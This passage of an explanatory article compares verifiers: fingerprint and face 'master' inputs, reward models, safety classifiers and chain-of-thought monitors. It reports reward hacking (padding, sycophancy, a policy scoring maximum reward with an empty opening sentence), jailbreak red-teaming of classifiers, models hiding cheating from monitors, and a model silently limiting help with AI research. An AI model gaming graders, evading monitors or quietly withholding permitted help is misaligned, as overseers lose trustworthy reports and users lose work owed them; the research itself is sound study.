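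DeepMasterPrints worked only partly on matchers other than the one used in the search. At the 0.1% setting, a print based on inked fingerprints matched 23% of subjects on an older open-source matcher but only 0.8% on a newer commercial one. A print based on images from an electronic sensor matched 2.8% on the older matcher and 3.6% on the newer one. At 0.01%, neither print matched more than 0.83% of subjects on either matcher. In all of these experiments, the researchers gave images or templates directly to the matching software, so the results do not account for the difficulty of making a physical fake that works on a real sensor.

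### The worst input instead of the average one

A false accept rate averages over the people who supplied the test samples, so it can stay low even when one sample matches many users. Suppose a system has 10,000 users and testers try 1,000 samples. If 999 of the samples each match one user and the last matches 2,000, the false accept rate is about 0.03%. An attacker who submits the last sample succeeds against 20% of users.

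The wolf attack probability measures this worst case. Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009), in *A new framework for constructing matching algorithms secure against the wolf attack*, define it as

WAP = max over inputs w of the average over users v of P(w is accepted as v)

The maximum covers every possible input, including ones that no human body could produce. It applies to an attacker who knows how the system works but has no sample from the person under attack.

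Any input that an attacker finds sets a minimum for the wolf attack probability. The DeepMasterPrint implies a minimum of around 22.5% for VeriFinger at the 0.1% setting, if the test subjects were typical. Finding the exact value is much harder, since an unsuccessful search may have missed the worst input.

Inuma and colleagues propose setting a separate threshold for each input to limit the wolf attack probability. An input that lies close to everybody's template must then be unusually close to the claimed user's template to be accepted. If an input's distances to users' templates follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, a threshold of *m* − 3.7*s* lets it match only about one user in 10,000.

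The method guarantees the limit for every input if these distances are known exactly, but a real system has to estimate them, including for inputs unlike any it has seen. The method also falsely rejects an owner when their sample resembles many other people's. Inuma and colleagues consider these false rejects unavoidable, because a system that accepted such a sample from its owner would also accept it from an attacker.

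### Voice and face matchers

Marras and colleagues applied the same idea to voices. They adjusted recordings to resemble as many speakers as possible, then tested them on people whose voices had not been used to make the adjustments. With the threshold set for a 1% false accept rate, a single recording matched 69% of women or 38% of men on average. They attribute the difference to an accidental bias in the networks that compute the embeddings. The 1% rate is 100 times NIST's limit, so these figures probably overstate the risk to a strictly configured system.

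Early work on "master faces" reported similar success, but later studies found that this success depended on outdated matchers. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) concluded that these faces do not generalise well to new people or new face recognition models. It also argued on theoretical grounds that a matcher that separates identities perfectly can distinguish far more people than any one face can match, so each master face covers a negligible share of them.

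That argument applies to a single face and an ideal matcher, but real matchers are imperfect and attackers usually get several attempts. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose sets of faces that together match as many people as possible. They tailored these sets to the target's matcher by using the same commercial face recognition service, so hiding match scores on the target itself would not have stopped them.

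Paik and colleagues tested several open-source matchers and systems built on Amazon's Rekognition service, allowing 5 to 30 attempts. The chosen faces succeeded 2.0 to 8.2 times as often as the same number of ordinary attempts at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and 1.8 to 9.5 times as often at 1 in 100,000.

The absolute risk is still small. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, thirty ordinary attempts have a 0.3% chance of success, and the largest multiple would raise this to about 2.4%. Paik and colleagues' results show that some inputs still pass modern matchers more often than the false match rate implies. But they do not suggest that one face could unlock a large share of phones, which the early fingerprint results might lead one to expect.

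### How current standards respond

Current standards limit ordinary false accepts, the acceptance of fakes and the number of attempts separately. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the guidelines it published in July 2025, and the FIDO Alliance's certification rules of January 2025 set these limits:

| | NIST | FIDO Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strangers | 1 in 10,000 comparisons, for every demographic group | 1% or 0.01% of transactions in laboratory tests, depending on level |
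| Fake samples | Under 7% accepted (recommended) | 15% or 7% accepted for each of 14 types of fake, depending on level |
| Consecutive failures | 5, or 10 with fake detection, before delays begin | 5 transactions for remote face checks |

NIST requires fake detection for faces, recommends it for fingerprints and irises, and forbids voice comparison. It also requires a fixed threshold, which appears to rule out Inuma and colleagues' proposal to set a separate threshold for each input, though NIST's stated reason is that varying the threshold by demographic group is not feasible.

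NIST's 0.01% limit applies to a single comparison, whereas FIDO's applies to a transaction, which ends when the device accepts or rejects the user and may include several attempts. If a phone checks each touch against 12 stored impressions, it may need a false match rate of about 0.0008% per comparison to keep the rate for a one-touch transaction at 0.01%. The MasterPrint experiments went no lower than 0.01% per comparison, so they don't show how well a phone that meets FIDO's stricter limit would resist the attack.

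FIDO also accounts for people who enrol several fingers. It applies the formula for repeated tries, counting each enrolled finger as one try, and requires the result to be at most 1 in 10,000. A product with a rate of 1 in 10,000 per finger can therefore allow only one enrolled finger, while one with a rate of 1 in 50,000 can allow five.

Neither standard's error limits cover the worst possible input. The limit on accepting ordinary strangers applies to an average over volunteers, and FIDO's limit on accepting fakes applies to an average over samples of one type of fake. FIDO's rules for remote face checks also cover software that bypasses the camera and submits images directly, but vendors only have to document their protections, and laboratories only have to check the documents.

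Attempt limits help even when nobody knows the worst input, because they restrict how many candidates an attacker can try on the target. After the first 5 or 10 failures, NIST requires a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 50 total failures, or 100 with fake detection, the system must turn off biometric login. Someone with a stolen phone could make all 50 attempts in about half an hour, but with ordinary fingers they would have only about a 0.5% chance of success at NIST's maximum false match rate. NIST allows agencies to set lower limits on attempts.

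Attempt limits do not stop an attacker from searching elsewhere first. The MasterPrint researchers searched on their own copy of the matcher, and Paik and colleagues used a commercial service, so neither search would use up any attempts on a victim's device. AI developers cannot rely on attempt limits when they train a model on a verifier's scores, because the training algorithm needs a score for every output.

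## Reward models: score differences that do not track quality

No program can check exactly whether a summary is clear or advice is sensible. For tasks like these, developers train a reward model, usually a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They then use that number to train a policy, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Learning scores from comparisons

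Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model scores both, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference into the probability that a person would prefer response *a* to response *b*:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being the annotator's choice. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response the annotator chose (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This penalty is 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

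The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions. A score therefore has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. These comparisons are enough for best-of-*n* selection and GRPO, which need no threshold.

### Tolerance without a threshold

A reward model still has to tolerate harmless variation. Its training data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so it must generalise over wording, length and style, and it gives many dissimilar responses similar scores. This generalisation takes the place of the acceptance margin. The equivalent of a false accept is a poor response that outscores a better one.

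Some of these errors come from the annotators. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), people find complex answers hard to judge and may treat length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model learns the same preference, and policies trained on it pad their answers with repetition and empty phrases. Larger reward models do not necessarily make fewer such errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested three public reward models that differed roughly tenfold in size and found that they favoured sycophantic answers on a similar share of prompts.

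*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one. Many of the pairs concern law and compliance, where the good and flawed responses have almost the same average length. Eight open reward models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. When the flaw was the removal of appropriate caveats, the range was 21% to 77%. The model that scored 21% on these pairs scored 74% overall, so its average accuracy hid a strong preference for overconfident answers.

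### The rise and fall of true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy exploits such errors. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the same responses with the gold model, treating its score as the true reward within the experiment.

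They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of a response's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the responses the new policy writes. For best-of-*n* selection, it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward *R* followed these curves:

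Best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* curve gives:

| Candidates | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

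Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

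Normally distributed errors unrelated to quality would have slowed the rise in gold reward but not reversed it, so the reward model must also have made errors of another kind. Gao and colleagues attribute these mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. A policy that writes ever longer answers will then produce false accepts far inside the acceptance region.

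### What later studies added

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They classed a response as unfamiliar if, judging by the reward model's training data, it contained a word or word fragment that should not occur at that point. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with familiar responses but only 58.1% of pairs with unfamiliar ones, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Unfamiliar responses became more common as the language model was trained, so the reward model became less reliable even though it had not changed.

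Other models show the same rise and fall. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a policy against a standard reward model with 1.1 billion parameters, and the gold reward rose early and then collapsed. But their gold model learned from the same human preferences as the proxy, so it may share biases such as a preference for length. Gao and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their set-up does not capture differences between the labels and what people want. Experiments with gold models may therefore understate the problem.

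Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of *K* can improve average quality by at most σ√(2K). The training data impose a second limit, because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 ln 2M) above average. The smaller limit applies, so moving the policy further doesn't help once it has used all the information in the comparisons.

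They tested the second limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*). For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. A curve based on log *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. These experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

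### Limiting the search with a KL penalty

Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximises

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the earlier example, a feature occurs in one response in 10,000 and earns 20 undeserved points. If other responses score about zero, the best policy produces the feature in 69% of its responses when λ = 2, but in only 0.5% when λ = 5. The stronger penalty doesn't correct any score, so it also holds back real improvements. When one response deserves a 2-point lead over another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7 when λ = 2, but only 1.5 when λ = 5.

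In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty affected the gold reward in the same way as early stopping. It did not raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Fu and Xue's policy collapsed despite a small penalty. Dai and colleagues point out that the penalty measures distance from the starting model, not how reliably the reward model can judge a response, which is what matters. Their alternative assigns the lowest possible value to words that the reward model's training data do not support, and leaves the policy free to choose among familiar responses.

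### When rare errors are very large

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, even though its responses are no better than that model's.

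For example, suppose a worthless response scores *t* points and typical responses score zero. If the policy writes the worthless response with probability 10/*t*, its average reward rises by 10 points. The KL cost depends on how rare the response was originally. In the table, its original probability is 1/*t*² in the heavy-tailed case and e^−*t* in the light-tailed one:

| Score *t* | New share of responses | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
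|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the penalty falls towards zero as the errors get larger. In the last row, the average reward has risen by 10 points even though 9,999 of every 10,000 responses are the same as before. With a light tail, the penalty for the same increase is always about 10.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In the last heavy-tailed case, the starting model would write the worthless response only once in 10 billion tries. Existing reward models also appear to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 chatbot responses with a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched directly for text with a very high score, but using the best result in 1% of responses would raise the average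 reward by only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13.4.

Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They doubt that errors are independent in practice. For example, a reward model that overvalues length would violate this condition. Light tails therefore don't rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

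### Models that score reasoning steps

Scores with a fixed maximum cannot have heavy tails, but policies can still exploit the verifier. Process reward models score each step of a worked solution, typically between 0 and 1. In principle, this gives a policy more information than a single verdict on the final answer.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two families of these models, Skywork and Qwen. Rephrasing a solution changed the score from each family's 7-billion-parameter version by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so both tolerated benign variation well. But deleting the question lowered the score by only 0.20 for Skywork and 0.07 for Qwen, even though nobody can tell whether a solution answers a question they haven't seen.

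Tiwari and colleagues then used process reward models to train a small policy on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. With a smaller Skywork model, the training reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, they rephrased its solutions to held-out problems without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions scored | Average reward |
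|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, which suggests that this part came from style. The other 57% did not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since almost all the answers were still wrong. The problems were very hard for such a small policy, so it had few opportunities to earn reward by solving them.

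When trained against the Qwen process reward model, the policy learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model checks each step for mistakes and gives the whole solution the score of its worst step. A response that makes no mathematical claims contains no mistakes, so the policy reached the maximum reward within 100 training steps while its accuracy fell to zero.

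An earlier test had suggested that the Qwen model was more robust than the smaller Skywork model. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings they found raised the Skywork model's average score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924, while the same method lowered the Qwen model's score from 0.287 to 0.245. Despite resisting this search, the Qwen model was vulnerable to a much simpler exploit that emerged during training.

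*ScalePRM* (2025) describes two other exploits. One policy attempted the assigned problem, then appended a different problem it had already solved and received full marks. Others split their work into more and more steps. Requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it blocked the first exploit, but models still inflated the number of steps when step scores counted toward the reward.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that when a process reward model's combined step scores replaced an exact check as the reward, the scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat. Gupta and Joshi report a more severe case, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

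Agrawal and colleagues' method uses the process reward model only when every answer in a group is wrong, since such a group gives GRPO no training signal. Before training, every answer was wrong for 45.6% of the prompts in one mathematics dataset. Across six benchmarks, the method improved average accuracy by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. It requires an exact check, so it cannot help with tasks without one.

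### Repairing a single reward model

Liu and colleagues' method, HARVE, corrects known errors by editing the last layer of a reward model. The model represents each response as a list of numbers, called features, and computes the score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. HARVE takes pairs in which the model wrongly prefers the flawed response and averages the differences between their features to get a direction associated with the flaw. It then subtracts the part of the weights that points in this direction, which makes the score less sensitive to it and requires no further training.

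Liu and colleagues edited each of the eight reward models, targeting the three or four types of flaw on which it did worst. They report that the edited models preferred the good response 21.1 percentage points more often on these types, and 2.4 points more often on RM-Bench, a separate test. Their results for individual models imply larger averages of about 24 and 5 points. Accuracy on the other types of flaw changed by between −1.9 and +4.4 points. The edits had some side effects, such as a drop from 36% to 29% in one model's accuracy on RM-Bench's mathematics questions. All these results come from fixed pairs of responses. A policy trained against an edited model could still find flaws that the edit left in place.

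Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and reduce the influence of scores that seem unreliable. An error does the most harm when it reverses the sign of a response's advantage, because training then pushes the policy the wrong way. They calculate the smallest change to the last layer's weights that would flip the sign for response *i*:

Δᵢ = |Aᵢ| / ‖hᵢ − h̄‖

Here the advantage Aᵢ is the response's score minus the group's average score, and the denominator is the distance between the response's features and the group's average features. The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δᵢ, where ε sets the degree of caution. For example, if two responses both have an advantage of 0.5 but lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the group average, then with ε = 0.05 the first keeps 90% of its advantage and the second keeps 50%.

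Ono and colleagues trained policies on summarisation and instruction-following tasks and compared the responses using a gold model. Their method had a higher win rate than the alternatives in most settings. But it relies on the direction of the last layer's weights being correct. If a response stands out mainly because of a feature that the reward model strongly but wrongly rewards, Δᵢ is large and the response keeps most of its undeserved advantage.

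## Safety classifiers: thresholds set to spare ordinary users

A reward model can rank responses without a threshold, but the filter on a public chatbot needs one because it has to either pass or block each message. Since nearly all messages are harmless, the filter's designers set the threshold largely to avoid refusing ordinary users.

### How a classifier guards a chatbot

A safety classifier is usually a language model that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful in some defined way. An input classifier reads the user's request before the chatbot answers. An output classifier reads the answer as the chatbot writes it and updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word). If either score exceeds its threshold, the system refuses the request or stops the answer partway. A high score leads to rejection, so raising the threshold makes a safety classifier more lenient, unlike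 a fingerprint reader, which becomes stricter.

An output classifier has to decide early, since the system cannot take back text the user has already read. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested their system on 10,000 answers to attempted attacks. It blocked 96.7% of the answers, but in 1.17% of the attempts the chatbot had written something harmful before the block.

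### Refusal budgets and base rates

Developers often limit the share of harmless requests they are willing to refuse, then look for the thresholds that catch the most attacks within that limit. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds under three such limits. On WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the system could refuse at most 5% of single messages, and at most 0.5 percentage points more of the longer conversations than the model without classifiers did. On OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals, it could refuse at most 5 percentage points more than that model.

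The budget for wrong refusals has to be small because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that refuses 0.1% of harmless requests wrongly refuses about 10,000 of them a day. Even if it catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests, fewer than one refusal in 100 is correct.

A stricter threshold would catch more. If each halving of the misses doubles the wrong refusals, the daily figures are:

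| Harmless requests refused | Wrong refusals | Harmful requests missed | Extra wrong refusals per extra harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | – |
| 0.2% | 20,000 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 0.4% | 40,000 | 2.5 | 8,000 |
| 0.8% | 80,000 | 1.25 | 32,000 |

Each step adds four times as many wrong refusals per harmful request stopped as the one before, because it adds twice as many wrong refusals and removes half as many misses. Whether stopping one harmful request justifies 2,000 wrong refusals depends on the harm. That many would be absurd for stopping a rude joke but might be easily justified for stopping help with a nerve agent. A refusal budget implicitly sets how many wrong refusals are acceptable to stop one more harmful request, even if nobody has written down how bad a miss would be.

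False rejects are easy to measure because harmful requests are so rare. Nearly everything the classifier flags in ordinary traffic is a mistake, so the overall refusal rate is a good estimate of the false reject rate. Ordinary traffic contains too few harmful requests to estimate the miss rate this way.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, train their classifiers using a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. The one for chemical weapons blocks content about acquiring and producing certain restricted chemicals. It allows many other subjects, including high-school chemistry, common medications and the chemistry of cooking. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each category, and automated rewording and translation add variety. The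 researchers also add ordinary harmless text to the training data.

Including synthetic harmless examples from the allowed categories improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%, even though the classifiers already had the pool of ordinary text. A classifier that has seen many examples of harmless chemistry can give such text low scores, so the threshold can be stricter without exceeding the same limit on refusals.

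The paper's best-known result comes from a prototype that guarded against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, a practice called red-teaming, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets a model to answer nearly all harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

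None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions, and none matched the unguarded model's full detail on more than five. Some apparent successes came from weaknesses in the grading, since very long answers could collect points through volume alone. One report seemed to succeed completely only because a software error kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it.

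This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. At the invented traffic level above, that would mean 4.4 million wrong refusals a day, so no one could have deployed it for general use.

Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. They tested this version, which had an acceptable refusal rate, only against automated attacks. The thousands of hours of red-teaming were done on the earlier version, which refused nearly half of all traffic.

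### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) closed part of this gap by red-teaming systems with low refusal rates. They kept the method of generating training data but changed the design in three steps.

The older design used separate classifiers for requests and answers. A classifier that reads an answer without the request can rate a harmful answer as clearly harmless, and a stricter threshold would not prevent this error. The first step was therefore an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

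Checking everything twice takes a lot of compute, so in the second step a smaller classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. The small classifier could have a low threshold because wrongly flagging harmless traffic led to a second check rather than a refusal.

The third step replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot already computes while writing its answer. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, versus about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores to make the final decision.

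Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Live traffic refused | Classifier cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
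| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in cost is the clearest result. The final system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier. (The last column compares classifiers with one another, and does not give their cost as a share of the chatbot's.)

The drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it.

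The evidence suggests that the final system is more robust than the older design, but it rests on few events. If the two were equally vulnerable, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The red-teaming campaigns also differed in their rewards, some of their questions and the version of Claude under attack. In 1,736 hours of red-teaming on the final system, no one found an attack that got answers to all eight questions. Participants in the bounty programme found no such attack on the system with two classifiers in sequence either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

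### Ordinary traffic and determined attackers

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the final system in the background on a month of live traffic. Ordinary users are not trying to trigger the classifier, so next month's rate will probably be similar unless the mix of topics changes. The miss rate is much less stable because it depends on who is attacking and how long they search for a way past the classifier.

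When Cunningham and colleagues ran about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming past their best probe, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. But the people who wrote those attacks were not working against that probe, so they could not adjust to its refusals. Attackers could adjust when they tested the final system, and they found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. That rate doesn't measure the chance that a harmful request gets through, because most of the queries were steps in a search for a strategy that the attacker could then reuse.

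The effort needed to find an attack is more informative. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, according to the person who found it. Developers can increase this effort by suspending accounts that trigger many refusals. Cunningham and colleagues counted only red-teamers who had more than 5% of their queries refused. That is at least 100 times the average rate in live traffic, so such accounts should be easy to spot.

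A defence that sometimes fails can still be useful if an attacker needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of many steps, where someone with an unguarded model completes each step 95% of the time. Based on their best red-teamer's results, they assume that an attacker on the guarded model gets full detail 60% of the time and otherwise gets half the detail, which leaves a 50% chance of completing the step. The average chance per step is then 77%, and completing 50 steps in a row becomes tens of thousands of times less likely. The calculation treats the steps as independent and allows no second tries. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers can ask again or recover from a mistake, so the true reduction could be far smaller.

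### Subjects where harmless and harmful requests look alike

Wrong refusals fall unevenly across subjects. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points across all traffic but by 3.4 points in users' conversations about chemistry. The classifiers wrongly refused 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. A refusal budget averaged over all traffic can hide this unevenness. A classifier that refused 5% of requests in a field with 2% of the traffic, and nothing else, would meet a budget of 0.1%.

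Part of the problem is that the classifier is not good enough at difficult chemistry. Larger classifiers flagged fewer harmless requests while catching the same share of attacks, so a better classifier can improve the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks across thresholds.

Another part of the margin would remain even if the classifier read every request perfectly, because it judges text and the danger may lie in the person's purpose. A nurse and a poisoner can both ask what dose of a drug is lethal, and a security engineer and an intruder may need to understand the same software flaw. When the requests are identical, the system must accept both or refuse both. Most people who ask have good reasons, so developers tend to accept a wide range of requests. Fiction also needs a margin, because a thriller can describe a poisoning in frightening terms without containing usable instructions.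 The classifier therefore has to tolerate alarming language and judge the technical detail.

Anthropic moved this margin in both directions when it changed Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. In early July, the company added a classifier that blocked one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) notes that the change could lead to more wrong refusals. The 99% figure applies to a technique that Anthropic already knew about, and a new technique could succeed much more often.

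In August, Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer "fallbacks", in which the system hands a biology question to a less capable model. Users should see far fewer of them when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, remained blocked (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Some users could also expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time.

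A fall in fallbacks is not enough to tell how many more harmful requests now get through. If the classifier improved, there may be no increase, but if Anthropic only loosened the threshold, misses must have risen. A false reject annoys users less when it leads to a fallback rather than a refusal, because they still get an answer, so the threshold can be stricter for the same amount of annoyance.

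Developers can also use information other than the text. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, which it released alongside Fable 5, so whether some sensitive work is allowed depends partly on who is asking.

Users can report wrong refusals only if they notice them. Under Anthropic's original policy, Fable 5 would limit its help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic agreed to make these interventions visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

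### Screening training data

Developers also use classifiers to remove harmful material before a model learns from it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists work from August 2025 on filtering the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Sharma and colleagues consider filtering less flexible than guarding a finished model. A developer who discovers a new danger can retrain a small classifier quickly, but changing the filter doesn't affect a model already trained on the old data.

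The consequences of the two errors also change. A false accept can affect every later conversation, while a false reject removes one document from a huge collection and inconveniences no user, so the threshold can be much stricter than on a chatbot. The loss becomes serious only if the discarded documents are concentrated in one subject, such as virology, because the model may then know too little to help legitimate researchers.

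A data screen judges what a document contains, but the developer cares about what training on the document will do to the model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately one-sided stress test in which harmful training data could pass a screen similar to Anthropic's own when whoever wrote the data could practise against that screen.

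### When a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward

Some classifiers check for misconduct by the model itself. One common kind, the chain-of-thought monitor, reads the reasoning a model writes before its answer and judges whether the model is cheating on its task. Adding these verdicts to the training reward puts direct pressure on the model to pass the monitor, while only recording them does not.

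Suppose a model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests and another when the monitor flags no cheating. The model can solve the problem honestly 20% of the time, so an honest attempt earns 1.2 points on average. Cheating always passes the tests, so it earns 1 point if the monitor flags it and 2 if it does not. If the monitor flags 90% of cheats, cheating earns 1.1 points on average, slightly less than an honest attempt, and training at first discourages it. But if the monitor's errors are systematic, a kind of cheat that it tends to miss earns close to 2 points on average, and training makes that kind more common.

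The monitor then also becomes less useful as a measurement, because fewer alerts could mean either that the model has stopped cheating or that its reasoning no longer reveals the cheating. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that adding a monitor's verdict to the reward made the monitor less accurate in all three training environments. In two of them, accuracy also fell sharply when the reward covered only the task. Keeping a monitor out of the reward avoids one source of error, but developers still need to recheck its accuracy as training changes the model.

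## Automated tests and numerical checks

For many tasks in mathematics and programming, developers need neither a reward model nor a classifier, because an ordinary program can check the result. Such a program ignores tone and style, but it still has to tolerate harmless variation. Three kinds are common:

| Grader | What it must tolerate | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching: compares the final answer with a known solution | Different ways of writing the same answer | False rejects |
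| Unit tests: run the submitted program on chosen inputs | Different programs that do the same job | False accepts |
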